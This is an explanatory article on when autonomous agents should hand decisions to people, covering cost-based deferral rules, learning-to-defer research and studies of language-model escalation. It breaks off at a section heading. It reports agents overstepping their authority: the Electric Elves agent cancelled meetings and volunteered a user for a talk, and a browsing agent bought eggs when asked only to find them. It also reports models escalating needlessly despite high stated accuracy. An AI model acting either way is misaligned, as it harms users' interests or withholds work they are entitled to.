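# When an Autonomous Agent Should Hand a Decision to a Human

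## What it means for an agent to hand over a decision

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that pursues a task without a person directing each step. Few such agents can finish every task they start. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) gives the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. It may get stuck in a tight corner, be unable to climb the stairs to the next floor it should clean, or diagnose a failed sensor that only a technician can repair. In each case, the cleaning stops until a person helps.

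Zilberstein calls a machine like this a semi-autonomous system, which can work alone under some conditions but may need human intervention to reach its goals. He notes that artificial intelligence has no standard definition of autonomy, but that researchers generally use the word to mean that a system makes and carries out its own plan without human help, even when something unexpected happens. Many systems that people call autonomous are semi-autonomous by that definition.

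The same is true of language-model agents, a much newer kind of software. In these programs, a large language model, which is trained on text to produce text, chooses what to do next and does it through software tools. These tools let an agent run code, call outside services and message other agents, among other things, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

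A handover is any step an agent takes to let a person make a decision. The term covers much more than giving that person direct control.

### Four forms of handover

An agent can ask a question, seek approval, transfer control, or stop and wait.

When an agent asks a question, the person supplies a fact or a preference and the agent carries on. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, employs remote staff to answer questions from its cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends a specific request for information, and its driving software can use or reject the reply. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo (2024) compares this to phoning a friend, and reports that the car keeps working on the problem while it waits and resolves the vast majority of these situations without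 help.

It makes sense to count an agent's question to a person as a handover even when the agent can reject the answer, because the answer may still determine what the agent does. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the result of a US senator's inquiry into seven driverless-car companies, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The car's right to ignore the advice did not prevent the error. Software agents ask simpler questions. *AgentAtlas* (2026), a scheme for classifying the decisions agents make, gives the example of a user who writes "reschedule the meeting" when two meetings match.

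A request for approval differs from a question because the agent already has a specific action to propose and needs a yes or no. Waymo's driving software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks staff to confirm that choice first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that during a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on one Saturday, the requests formed a backlog, and slow replies in some cases added to the congestion. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes a web-browsing agent that should ask for approval before it submits an order or sends an email.

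In a transfer of control, the person performs the action. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, though remote staff in this industry generally do not steer, brake or accelerate. Operator had a "takeover mode" for passwords and payment details. The user typed them into the browser, and the agent did not collect or screenshot what the user entered.

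An agent can stop and wait for a human without having a specific question to ask. The Mars rover Curiosity enters a "safe mode" when it detects certain irregularities, then waits while engineers on Earth assess the situation and write a new plan. Meanwhile, it keeps its battery charged and its radio link open. This keeps it in what Zilberstein calls a live state, where it can still reach its goal with human help, and out of a dead end, where it no longer can. A software agent can also preserve what it needs to resume. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a design for scientific work in which the agent saves the conversation and a checkpoint of its files before it announces any pause of unknown length. The software can also check whether anyone is attending to the pause, so that an unattended process stops running up costs.

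Researchers have not settled on one list of these options. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan et al., 2026) lists acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and transferring control. *AgentAtlas* also lists six, but includes stopping and recovering from an error. Refusing ends the matter without passing the decision to anyone, so it is not a handover. Notifying the user is a borderline case. Thea, a robot system in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), has one tool that asks the user a question and waits, and another that only informs the user, for instance that the robot cannot do the task. Using the second tool hands over a decision only if the robot also stops.

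### What a person adds, and whether the agent plans for it

Zilberstein gives three advantages that a person may have over the system. First, the person may be better at observing or inferring the current situation. He cites a 2012 talk in which Sebastian Thrun, who led the early stages of Google's self-driving car project, acknowledged that the car could not yet reliably handle a police officer signalling traffic to stop or a plastic bag blowing across its path, which it may ignore. Second, the person may be able to take actions that the system cannot, such as climbing stairs. Third, the person may be better at an action both can attempt, such as removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it.

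None of these advantages is constant. People need time to switch from other tasks, and they get tired. Even skilled operators make mistakes or answer late. They also learn, sometimes a lot from little experience, so last month's estimate of an operator's ability may be wrong today.

Whether an agent can take any of this into account depends on how it plans. Zilberstein separates two types of semi-autonomous system:

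- A type I system plans as though it were the only actor. The Roomba may have no representation of the fact that a person could carry it to another floor, so no such step can appear in its plan, and it cannot work out whether the upstairs rooms are reachable.
- A type II system includes human actions in its plans, along with the uncertainty about them. A type II vacuum cleaner could text its owner "please move me to floor 2" and wait.

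Curiosity is type I even though it stops and reports to Earth, because its engineers programmed the stop in advance and the rover does not reason about what they will do next. A type I system can ask for help only at the points its designers picked, while a type II system can compare asking for help with other ways to reach its goal, and can ask before it is stuck.

Language-model agents mix the two types. Anthropic's documentation for developers describes two ways the user is brought in. In the first, Claude tries to use a tool that no rule has approved, and the surrounding software holds the action back. This is close to type I, because the model need not have planned for a person to be involved. In the second, Claude calls a tool that only asks the user a question, so a person is among the options it chooses from. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal assistants, makes the same distinction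 and routes both kinds of request through one channel, which suspends the work until the user replies. Listing a person among the tools still falls short of Zilberstein's type II, because a type II plan must also allow for a late or wrong reply.

### Five shortfalls

Zilberstein's three advantages start from the person, but someone designing a rule for handing over has to start by asking what the agent lacks that the decision needs. The table below sorts these lacks, or shortfalls, into five kinds. The grouping combines several literatures and is more a working convenience than an established classification.

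Research in robotics and automated planning describes limits on what an agent can sense and do, as well as the difficulty of complex problems. Zilberstein points out that many real problems have too many possible states for a planner to finish a complete plan before taking the first step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a software example in which a user asks for help understanding generative AI's effect on the US economy. Somebody has to break this request into smaller tasks before anyone can do it well.

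Systems engineering research highlights situations that an agent's designers did not anticipate. *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) observes that when a machine takes over the task of understanding its surroundings, designers struggle to define the limits of its environment and goals in advance. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) lists the human ability to understand new situations among the barriers between machine and human autonomy. That judgement predates today's language models, which can handle a much wider range of situations than the systems of 2018, but a given case may still fall outside that range.

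Vague instructions are a main concern of research on language-model agents, including *AgentAtlas*. Work on law and on aligning AI with human values also considers goals that nobody can write down in full. For such goals, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) holds that the agent should pursue the part of the objective it has in a way consistent with human values. Mirsky and colleagues give the everyday example of a user who asks an assistant to organise a busy week so that it balances work, family and personal activities.

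| Shortfall | What the agent lacks | Example | What the person supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and acting | An observation, or the ability to perform an action | A vacuum robot at the foot of the stairs | An observation, a physical action or a repair |
| Unanticipated situation | A rule or experience that covers the case | A Mars rover with an irregularity outside its plan | An interpretation of what is happening, and a new plan |
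| Complexity | A plan it can complete or check with the time and computing power it has | A broad research request about the economy | A division into smaller tasks, or a choice among candidate plans |
| Vague instruction | A fact or preference that the wording leaves out | "Reschedule the meeting", when two meetings match | The missing fact or preference |
| Goal that resists formal definition | A complete statement of what counts as success | A week that balances work and family | Judgement between competing aims, and corrections along the way |

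Real cases often involve two shortfalls at once. In Thrun's police officer example, the car has to detect the gesture, which is a sensing problem, but the situation is also unusual because the gesture overrides the traffic rules the car normally follows. In the busy week example, the instruction is vague, but even answers to every question about it would leave the user's idea of balance undefined.

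Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, show how hard the sorting can be in practice. The company analyzed 500,000 completed turns, which are stretches of work that end when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted. When the agent stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between proposed approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%), asking for missing credentials or access (12%) and getting approval before an action (11%). The diagnostic stops look like a sensing shortfall. The largest category could belong in any of three rows of the table, because the agent may be unable to work out which approach is best, the user may not have stated a preference, or the project may have no clear measure of success. The figures are limited because Claude did the classifying,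 the product serves mostly software engineers, and counting the reasons for stopping does not measure whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

### Shortfall and authority

In the 11% of stops that are for approval, an agent may have all the facts and abilities it needs and a sound plan, but lack authority, which is the right to act. Accountability, meaning who answers for the result, is a closely related reason to keep a decision with a person.

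*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) is a set of 156 test scenarios about when agents should check with their users. It treats permission as a separate reason to ask, one that can arise even when the agent has all the facts. An agent needs a fact when it asks which of two files named final_report.pdf the user means, but it needs permission when it asks whether it may permanently delete a file. One way to tell these needs apart is to imagine that the agent had perfect information and every ability, and ask whether it would still need a person. It would not need one to identify the right report, but it may well need one to approve the deletion.

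Merging the two reasons causes practical problems. When agents in Pochampally's tests stopped with a simple request for permission, a plain "yes" resolved it 97.5% of the time. The same reply worked far less reliably when the question mixed permission with something else, as one would expect if a "yes" grants authority but doesn't supply a missing fact.

People also find the line hard to draw. Three computer-science students labelled all the scenarios, and they agreed more often on whether the agent should act than on which response it should choose instead. In 12 pairs of scenarios, only the instruction differed, with the user asking for something narrower in one version. With the narrower request, the students' votes for acting fell from 80.6% to 52.8%, while each of ten language models became less likely to act by at least 78 percentage points. The wording of the request was therefore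 close to a strict limit for the models but a matter of judgement for the students. Three annotators are too few to establish what users in general would want. Still, the result fits Mirsky and colleagues' observation that people often state the outcome they want much more explicitly than the authority they mean to give.

A shortfall and a lack of authority can also occur together. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a case where a user asked Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. The instruction was vague about what to do after the search, and "find" does not obviously permit spending the user's money. The paper notes that an agent configured only to report would have returned a list. That configuration removes the authority to buy but leaves the instruction just as vague.

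Authority may also rest with someone other than the user. Zilberstein gives the example of Google's self-driving car, which could then complete a whole trip alone, although California's motor vehicle department still required a test driver who could take over at any time. The rule presumably arose from doubts about the car's abilities, but it applied however well the car drove on a given trip. In Anthropic's developer tools, an organisation can require approval for each use of certain connected tools, even in the mode that otherwise bypasses permission checks.

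Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy, or how far it operates without its user's involvement, separately from its capabilities. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while a simple one that runs calculations unattended has a lot. Better sensors or a stronger model may therefore remove a shortfall in capability, but a requirement for approval stays until whoever holds the authority relaxes it.

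## Weighing the cost of acting against the cost of asking

When an agent has the authority to act and the only doubt is whether it will act well, the choice between acting and handing over depends on the downsides of each. An agent that acts alone may make a mistake. A handover takes up someone's time and delays the work, and the person may get the decision wrong too.

### The basic rule

Five quantities are enough for a first version of the rule:

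- *p* is the probability that the agent decides wrongly if it acts alone.
- *h* is the probability that the person decides wrongly.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong decision, whoever makes it.
- *c* is the cost of interrupting the person, including the time they spend on the answer.
- *d* is the cost of the delay while the agent waits.

The expected loss of an option is the probability of each bad outcome times its cost, added up. If the agent acts, its expected loss is *pL*. If it hands over, it pays the cost of asking, *c* + *d*, for certain, and the person's possible error adds *hL*. The agent should therefore hand over when

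*pL* > *c* + *d* + *hL*

Moving *hL* to the left gives (*p* − *h*)*L* > *c* + *d*. The left side is now the value of the person's better judgement on this decision, and the right side is the cost of asking. A shortfall raises *p*, but that alone doesn't justify a handover, because the person also has to be better than the agent by enough to outweigh the cost of asking. If the person is no more likely to be right than the agent, the left side is zero or negative, and asking isn't worthwhile however high the stakes are.

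Suppose an agent that books deliveries has a 10% chance (*p*) of choosing the wrong depot, while the dispatcher has a 2% chance (*h*). A wrong delivery costs 200 (*L*), an interruption costs 5 (*c*) and the usual short wait costs 3 (*d*). Acting alone has an expected cost of 0.10 × 200 = 20, and asking has an expected cost of 5 + 3 + 0.02 × 200 = 12, so the agent should ask. The two costs are equal when *p* = *h* + (*c* + *d*)/*L*, which is 0.06 here, so the agent should act alone if its chance of error is below 6%.

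Suppose the dispatcher takes ten minutes to reply and each minute of delay costs 1.5. The delay cost rises from 3 to 15, which brings the total cost of handing over to 24. Acting still costs 20, so the agent should act, even though it is no more competent than before. The break-even *p* doubles to 0.12. With the other figures unchanged, handing over costs less only if the dispatcher replies within about seven minutes.

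This version of the rule assumes that the person is certain to reply, that acting and asking are the only options, and that the agent knows all five numbers. Much of the research on handing over decisions drops one of these assumptions.

### From rejecting a case to deferring to a person

The oldest form of the rule does not include a person. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* gives the version based on costs: the system should reject an input when the expected loss from classifying it is higher than a fixed cost of rejection (*pL* > *c* in the notation above). If a mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.1, the system should classify an input only when it is at least 90% confident. The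 rule has no *h* because the model does not include what happens to an input after it is rejected.

Research on "learning to defer" also accounts for the person who receives the rejected case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) traces the idea to a 2018 framework by Madras and colleagues, which compared a model's confidence with a human's. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved that when all errors carry the same loss and consulting the expert carries none, the best possible system defers each case that the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to get right. They also allow for a loss from consulting the expert. With the loss from an error set to 1, the system should then defer when *p* > *h* + *c*, which is the basic rule without a separate term for delay.

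Both probabilities in their result are for the individual case, so a classifier that beats the expert on average should still defer on cases where the expert is more likely to be right, perhaps because the expert has information the classifier never receives.

Mozannar and Sontag use a constructed example to show that it can be a mistake to train the classifier first and only then estimate, for each new case, whether it or the expert is more reliable and should decide. The data contain two groups, and the expert classifies the larger one perfectly. The classifier can only separate categories with a straight line. Training it on all the data reduces its average error over both groups, so the line probably fits neither. If the expert handled the larger group, the line could be fitted to the smaller group alone and would classify it well.

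Their remedy is to treat "defer" as one more category that the classifier can output, and to train the classifier and the handover rule together. Training always rewards the correct answer, and it also rewards deferring on examples the expert got right. The designer therefore has some control over *p*, because an agent of limited ability can specialise in what the person does badly.

Later work allows *h* and *c* to vary. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* describes a 2024 system that accounts for how many cases each expert can handle and for errors that differ in cost. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) address experts who change over time. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that a system has to consult experts to learn when it should consult them, a cost that earlier studies mostly left out.

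Whether to ask also depends on how busy the person already is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which a language model's uncertain answers join a queue for expert review. In the simplest case, where the expert finishes at most one review per round, adding a query to a queue of four creates five times as much expected waiting cost as adding it to an empty queue. An answer may therefore be worth sending for review when the queue is short but not when it is long, even if the model's confidence is the same.

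### Doing nothing as a third option

Unlike a classifier, which must handle every input, an assistant can often do nothing. Horvitz (1999) worked out a rule for this situation in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* and illustrated it with LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to view their calendar or make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for them to check.

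Horvitz gives each combination of what the agent does and what the user wants a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good the outcome is. The expected utility of acting is the utility of a wanted action times the probability that the user wants it, plus the utility of an unwanted action times the probability that the user does not. The expected utilities of doing nothing and of asking are calculated the same way. Asking typically does less harm than an unwanted action but is less useful than doing what the user wanted. Asking therefore tends to be best when the probability that the user wants the action falls between two thresholds, with doing nothing best below the lower one and acting best above the upper one.

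Some invented utilities show how the thresholds arise:

| | User wants it | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With these values, the program should do nothing when the probability is below about 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.86, and act when it is higher. Unwanted interruptions do more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If the utility of an unwanted question falls to 0.6 and that of an unwanted action to 0, the lower threshold rises to about 0.44 and the upper one stays the same. The program should then do nothing in many cases where it would previously have asked.

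A program does not have to calculate utilities for every decision. Horvitz notes that designers or users can set the thresholds directly, as users could in LookOut, but that any threshold implies a view about costs. The same holds for simpler rules. If the person is always right, telling an agent to ask whenever it is less than 90% sure makes sense only if a mistake costs ten times as much as asking.

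LookOut also learned when to interrupt. Horvitz found that the longer a message was, the longer people spent on it before they wanted scheduling help, up to a limit, so the program delayed its offer more for longer messages. If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. This did little harm, since the user could still open the calendar by hand. An unanswered question does much more harm when other people are waiting for the decision.

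### When the person is slow to answer

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied that more expensive kind of silence. They list four criteria that earlier researchers had used to decide when an agent should transfer control to a person:

- The expected utility of a transfer is higher than that of acting alone.
- The agent is highly uncertain.
- A wrong decision could cause significant harm.
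- The agent lacks the capability to make the decision.

Only expected utility includes every term in the basic rule. Uncertainty corresponds to *p*, harm to *L*, and a lack of capability to a *p* close to 1. An agent that considers only uncertainty will interrupt its user over trivial choices, such as a sandwich order. If it considers only harm, it will ask about every serious decision, even when it is almost certainly right and the user knows no more than it does.

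Scerri and colleagues also objected that, in all four, the agent chose once between acting and handing over, then stuck to that choice whatever happened. They had seen the results in Electric Elves, a set of office agents at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each researcher had an agent called Friday that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a presentation. Its hardest and most frequent decision was whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. Friday had some evidence, including the user's GPS location. The user generally knew better, but would not have tolerated constant questions.

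#### How the first version failed

The first version of Friday learned from its user's answers. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen features of the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used these records to build two decision trees, which are sets of branching rules. One chose an action, and the other determined whether to hand the decision to the user.

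Early tests went well, but when the rules led Friday to ask, it waited for an answer indefinitely. Colleagues arrived at the meeting room and wasted their time there because no decision came. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted on its own. With the agents running around the clock, this led to what Scerri and colleagues call dramatic failures:

- Friday cancelled one user's meeting with the division director, because it had over-generalised from its training examples.
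- Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- Friday postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a rule it had learned correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
- Friday volunteered a user for a presentation that he did not want to give, again after a time limit expired.

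If the user did not respond within five minutes, the time limit returned the decision to Friday. This ended the wait, but Friday was no better able to judge whether to cancel the meeting, and cancelling it would do no less harm.

#### Planning a sequence of transfers

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that the agent follows until someone makes the decision. Some steps, called transfers, give the decision to a person or back to the agent, possibly for a limited time. The others, called coordination changes, alter what the rest of the team expects, usually by moving a deadline. For example, the agent might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if there is no reply, ask again, and finally decide alone.

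The delivery example shows why a sequence can do better. Suppose the dispatcher replies after two minutes 70% of the time but otherwise takes an hour. As before, each minute of delay costs 1.5. The agent can also move the delivery slot back at a cost of 4, after which the rest of the hour's wait costs nothing.

| What the agent does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 20 |
| Asks and waits as long as it takes | 38.1 |
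| Asks, then acts alone if there is no reply after two minutes | 16.8 |
| Asks, then moves the slot if there is no reply after two minutes, and waits | 13.2 |

An agent that could only act at once or ask and wait would act. Adding a time limit makes asking worthwhile, and being able to move the deadline makes it better still. With a higher *L*, however, the time limit would be much less attractive, because in 30% of cases the agent would end up making a dangerous decision alone, as happened with the research meeting.

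The mathematical model by Scerri and colleagues does the same calculation in continuous time. The value of a decision made at time *t* is the expected quality of the decision, *EQ(t)*, minus the cost of having waited that long, *W(t)*. Since the agent does not know when the person will reply, it averages over the possible times, using the probability density *P(t)* of a reply at time *t*:

*EU* = ∫ *P(t)* [*EQ(t)* − *W(t)*] d*t*

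Here *EU* is the expected utility of leaving the decision with the person. A strategy with several steps has one such term for each period, and another for the utility lost by any change of deadline.

Under the model, an agent should take a decision back when the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's judgement over its own. If waiting costs accumulate steadily and a reply is equally likely at every moment, the expected cost of further waiting is the same after an hour as it was at the start, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. It should take the decision back if the costs accelerate, as they do when more and more people are waiting in a meeting room.

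Postponing a deadline is worthwhile if it prevents more harm from waiting than it causes. In the case that Scerri and colleagues analysed in detail, postponing helped most when a reply was moderately likely, because it is unnecessary if the user is about to answer and useless if they never will. They also proved that no fixed number of postponements is best in every situation.

Electric Elves users took an estimated five minutes on average to reply at their workstations and an hour on a handheld device. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model gave a value of 14.8 to the agent Friday deciding alone, −277 to waiting for the user without limit, and 41.9 to asking and later taking the decision back. For a large meeting where the user was absent and had only a passive role, asking first was worth no more than deciding alone. Waiting without limit had the lowest value in every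 case. Some of its values were extremely negative because the model assumes that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so the ranking is more informative than the numbers.

#### What happened in use

The second version of Friday chose its strategy with a Markov decision process, a standard planning model that lists situations, the actions available in each, their likely results and the penalties attached. Friday could work out the best action for about 2,800 situations per meeting. The new penalties addressed the first version's failures. Cancelling a meeting wrongly carried a large penalty, so Friday asked first. Each postponement also carried a penalty, so it chose one long delay over many short ones. Where its own judgement was poor, it could postpone the meeting to give the user more time.

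Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that Friday never repeated any of the four failures, and that its remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The users belonged to the research group that built the system, nobody ran the two versions side by side, and the planner treated every user's answer as correct, so *h* was zero. Users also adapted to the agent, and some started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

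Simulations suggest that sequences of transfers are useful beyond one office. Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers with different abilities and response times, and the best strategy involved more than one transfer in 70% of cases. When waiting did very little harm, the agent usually did best to leave the decision with the most capable person. When waiting did a lot of harm, it did best to give that person a short time to respond and then act itself. Longer sequences were useful mainly between those extremes.

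They also varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting and counted the situations in which Friday would ask its user. As the penalty increased, the number rose and then fell, because the penalty appears on both sides of the basic rule. Colleagues wait if Friday is wrong about its user's arrival, which raises *L*, and they also wait while Friday is waiting for a reply, which raises *d*. When the penalty is low, a mistake matters little and Friday can act without asking. When it is very high, waiting for a reply does too much harm.

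More than twenty years later, Mirsky and colleagues still list the timing of such transfers as an open problem for language-model agents, and they recommend adapting these strategies. The models would need to cover factors that a meeting scheduler could mostly ignore, such as whether an action can be undone and whether a software tool will do what the agent expects. They also warn that a handover achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide, which here means that *h* is high.

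### Whether language models follow the rule

A language-model agent usually has no planner of this kind and no explicit table of costs, but it still makes the choice every time it acts without asking. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured how eight models made that choice. The paper uses the basic rule and assumes the person is always right, so an agent should hand over a decision when its probability of being correct falls below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75%.

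The main tests used records of real human decisions, such as whether someone kept a hotel booking or a lender approved a loan. The model predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or hand the decision to a human. In most tests it also received the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases. Varying that accuracy let DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju find the level at which each model handed over half the time.

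These points varied widely between models. GPT-5-mini reached its point at 53% accuracy, so it acted on predictions that were little better than a coin toss. GPT-5-nano, from the same family, reached its point at 91%. Two models handed over more than half the time even when the stated accuracy was close to 100%. Neither model size nor family predicted where the point fell. The tests did not at first mention costs, so no single threshold was correct. But an organisation that swapped one model for another could change its handover policy without realising it.

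The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's confidence from how often it handed decisions over when it had no accuracy figure, and found overconfidence in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and situation. Averages can hide such errors. For example, GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true 78%, but were 38 percentage points too low in one loan situation and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment situation. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by a constant amount behaves as if its threshold were set too low by that amount.

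Stating the costs helped some models. When an error cost four times as much as asking, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0% of the time. Telling it the costs raised this only to 63.9%, and letting it reason at length made no difference alone. Doing both raised it to 78.8%, and raised GPT-5-mini from 64.7% to 87.1%. Further training on worked examples of the calculation brought Qwen3.5-9B to almost 100%, even on a type of task it had not been trained on.

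That last result depended on giving the model a reliable accuracy figure. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed it, the trained model made one up, typically between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. The share of correct choices fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as asking. The exact thresholds will not carry over to newer models, but the experiment shows that a model can learn to apply the inequality without being able to estimate the accuracy it requires.

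### Which term each shortfall makes hard to know

An agent that cannot observe something has trouble estimating *p*. A driverless car whose view is blocked by a parked lorry may know roughly how bad a collision would be, but it will struggle to judge how likely one is because it can't see whether somebody is behind the lorry. Estimating *p* is easier when the agent lacks an ability. A vacuum robot at the foot of the stairs will certainly fail if it tries to climb them, so *p* is 1, and the robot only has to decide whether cleaning the next floor is worth its owner's trouble.

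In a situation its designers did not anticipate, an agent may have no data for estimating *p*, and any figure it gives could be as baseless as those Qwen3.5-9B produced. Saketos and colleagues propose that an agent start by assuming its answers are always wrong and raise its estimate only as experts check them. At each stage, it uses the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the results so far. They chose this approach because the agent finds out whether it was right only when it hands a case over. If its first estimate is too high, it accepts its own answers, receives no corrections and keeps overestimating its accuracy. Starting with a low estimate means the agent asks many questions early on. The method also needs many similar cases to learn from, which an agent facing a truly new situation does not have.

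An agent may be able to estimate the cost and risk of any one plan but have too many plans to compare, so it cannot tell how much better the best one would be than the one it has. Deciding whether to hand over can be just as hard. With 25 possible decision-makers and eight transfers, there are about 150 billion possible sequences. Scerri and colleagues avoided this calculation for one of Friday's tasks, choosing when to close an auction for a presentation slot. The costs hardly changed from one auction to the next, so they replaced the planner with three lines of code that always left the decision with the human team leader for a time, then took it back. When they replayed the records of three auctions, the short program closed each one within a few hours of when the planner had.

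Vague instructions make *L* hard to estimate because the agent doesn't know which outcomes the user would regard as mistakes. If two meetings match a request to reschedule, moving the wrong one might be a small nuisance or might offend an important client. The user can settle this with a short answer, but the agent has to decide whether to ask before it knows how much the answer matters.

If nobody can define the goal formally, a short answer may not be enough, because the person may not be able to say how good or bad the possible outcomes would be either. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested something close to this case in a side experiment, where six models had to predict whom people would want a driverless car to save in an unavoidable accident. The models handed the decision over between 68% and 100% of the time, and receiving an accuracy figure made little difference for most of them. DosSantos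 DiSorbo and Ju take this as a sign that the models recognised the dilemmas as inherently uncertain. It could equally be a habit of avoiding moral questions, which would also lead a model to hand over whatever the figure was.

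## When the agent cannot sense or do what the task needs

A vacuum robot at the foot of the stairs can work out that it needs to go up, but it has no way to climb. A car with a lorry blocking its view is able to drive on but cannot detect whether anyone is behind the lorry. In other cases, an agent's sensors pick up everything that matters, but its software cannot identify what they have detected.

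### Missing data, unreadable data and missing abilities

An agent lacks data when it has no suitable sensor, or when its sensor is blocked or has failed. The human helper must then be able to get the missing data, perhaps from a different position, or repair the sensor.

An agent can have the data it needs but be unable to interpret it. Zilberstein reports Thrun's example of a self-driving car that encounters a plastic bag or a police officer. Its camera can record both, but the car can safely ignore only the bag. A car that stops for anything unusual will brake for bags, which is dangerous in fast traffic, and a car that ignores whatever it can't classify may drive past the officer. Driverless taxis now carry passengers, but any system that has to tell harmless oddities from important ones faces the same problem. A person can help in such cases by looking at the same image the agent has.

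More information doesn't help an agent that lacks an ability the task needs. A robot without arms can know which lift button to press and still need someone to press it.

Missing abilities are the easiest of these gaps to recognise, because the designer can list most of them in advance. An agent can usually detect a sensor that stops reporting, but it may miss a broken one that keeps producing plausible readings. Misinterpretation is the hardest for the agent to recognise, because it can assign similarly high confidence to wrong and correct classifications. The usual warning signs are low confidence or disagreement between estimates.

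### A person as an imperfect sensor

When an agent lacks information, a designer can treat a person as an extra sensor that is sometimes wrong. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) do this in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, using a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP extends the Markov decision process, which Friday used, to agents that cannot see the true state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, together called its belief, and updates them after every observation. The model therefore also specifies how likely each observation is in each state. Asking a person is modeled as an action, and the person's answer as an observation.

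In this model, the person reports on the state and the agent chooses the action. For example, a person might tell a robot which corridor it is in but not which way to go.

#### Updating on an answer

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that an object in its path is harmless, and it asks a person who is right 95% of the time, whether the object is harmless or dangerous. In 1,000 such cases, 900 objects are harmless and 100 are dangerous:

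| | Person answers "harmless" | Person answers "not harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| 900 harmless objects | 855 | 45 |
| 100 dangerous objects | 5 | 95 |

Of the 860 objects that the person calls harmless, 855 really are, so that answer raises the agent's belief from 90% to 99.4%. The person calls 140 objects "not harmless", and 95 of those are dangerous. Bayes' rule gives the same result directly:

*P*(dangerous | "not harmless") = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.68

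Even though the person is 95% reliable, an object they warn about therefore has a 32% chance of being harmless. Harmless objects are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a low error rate makes many of the warnings false.

Whether the question was worth asking depends on what the agent would do with each answer. Suppose the loss is 100 for hitting a dangerous object and 20 for braking for a harmless one. Without help, the expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10 for driving on and 0.90 × 20 = 18 for braking, so the agent drives on. If it asks, it can drive on after "harmless" and brake after "not harmless", which reduces the expected loss to 0.005 × 100 + 0.045 × 20 = 1.4. This is a reduction of 8.6, so the agent should ask if the interruption and the delay together add a loss of less than 8.6.

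The same answer can be useless to an agent that is already confident. If the agent starts out 99.9% sure that the object is harmless, a warning from the same person raises its estimate of the chance of danger to only about 1.9%. Driving on is still the better choice, so neither answer would change what the agent does.

Delay is a serious problem when the object is in front of a moving car. Zilberstein cites research suggesting that a driver who has too little time after the system detects an unexpected object is unlikely to understand the situation well enough to decide. Asking the driver about such an object is generally useful only if the car can safely slow down or stop first.

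#### Asking twice, and getting no answer

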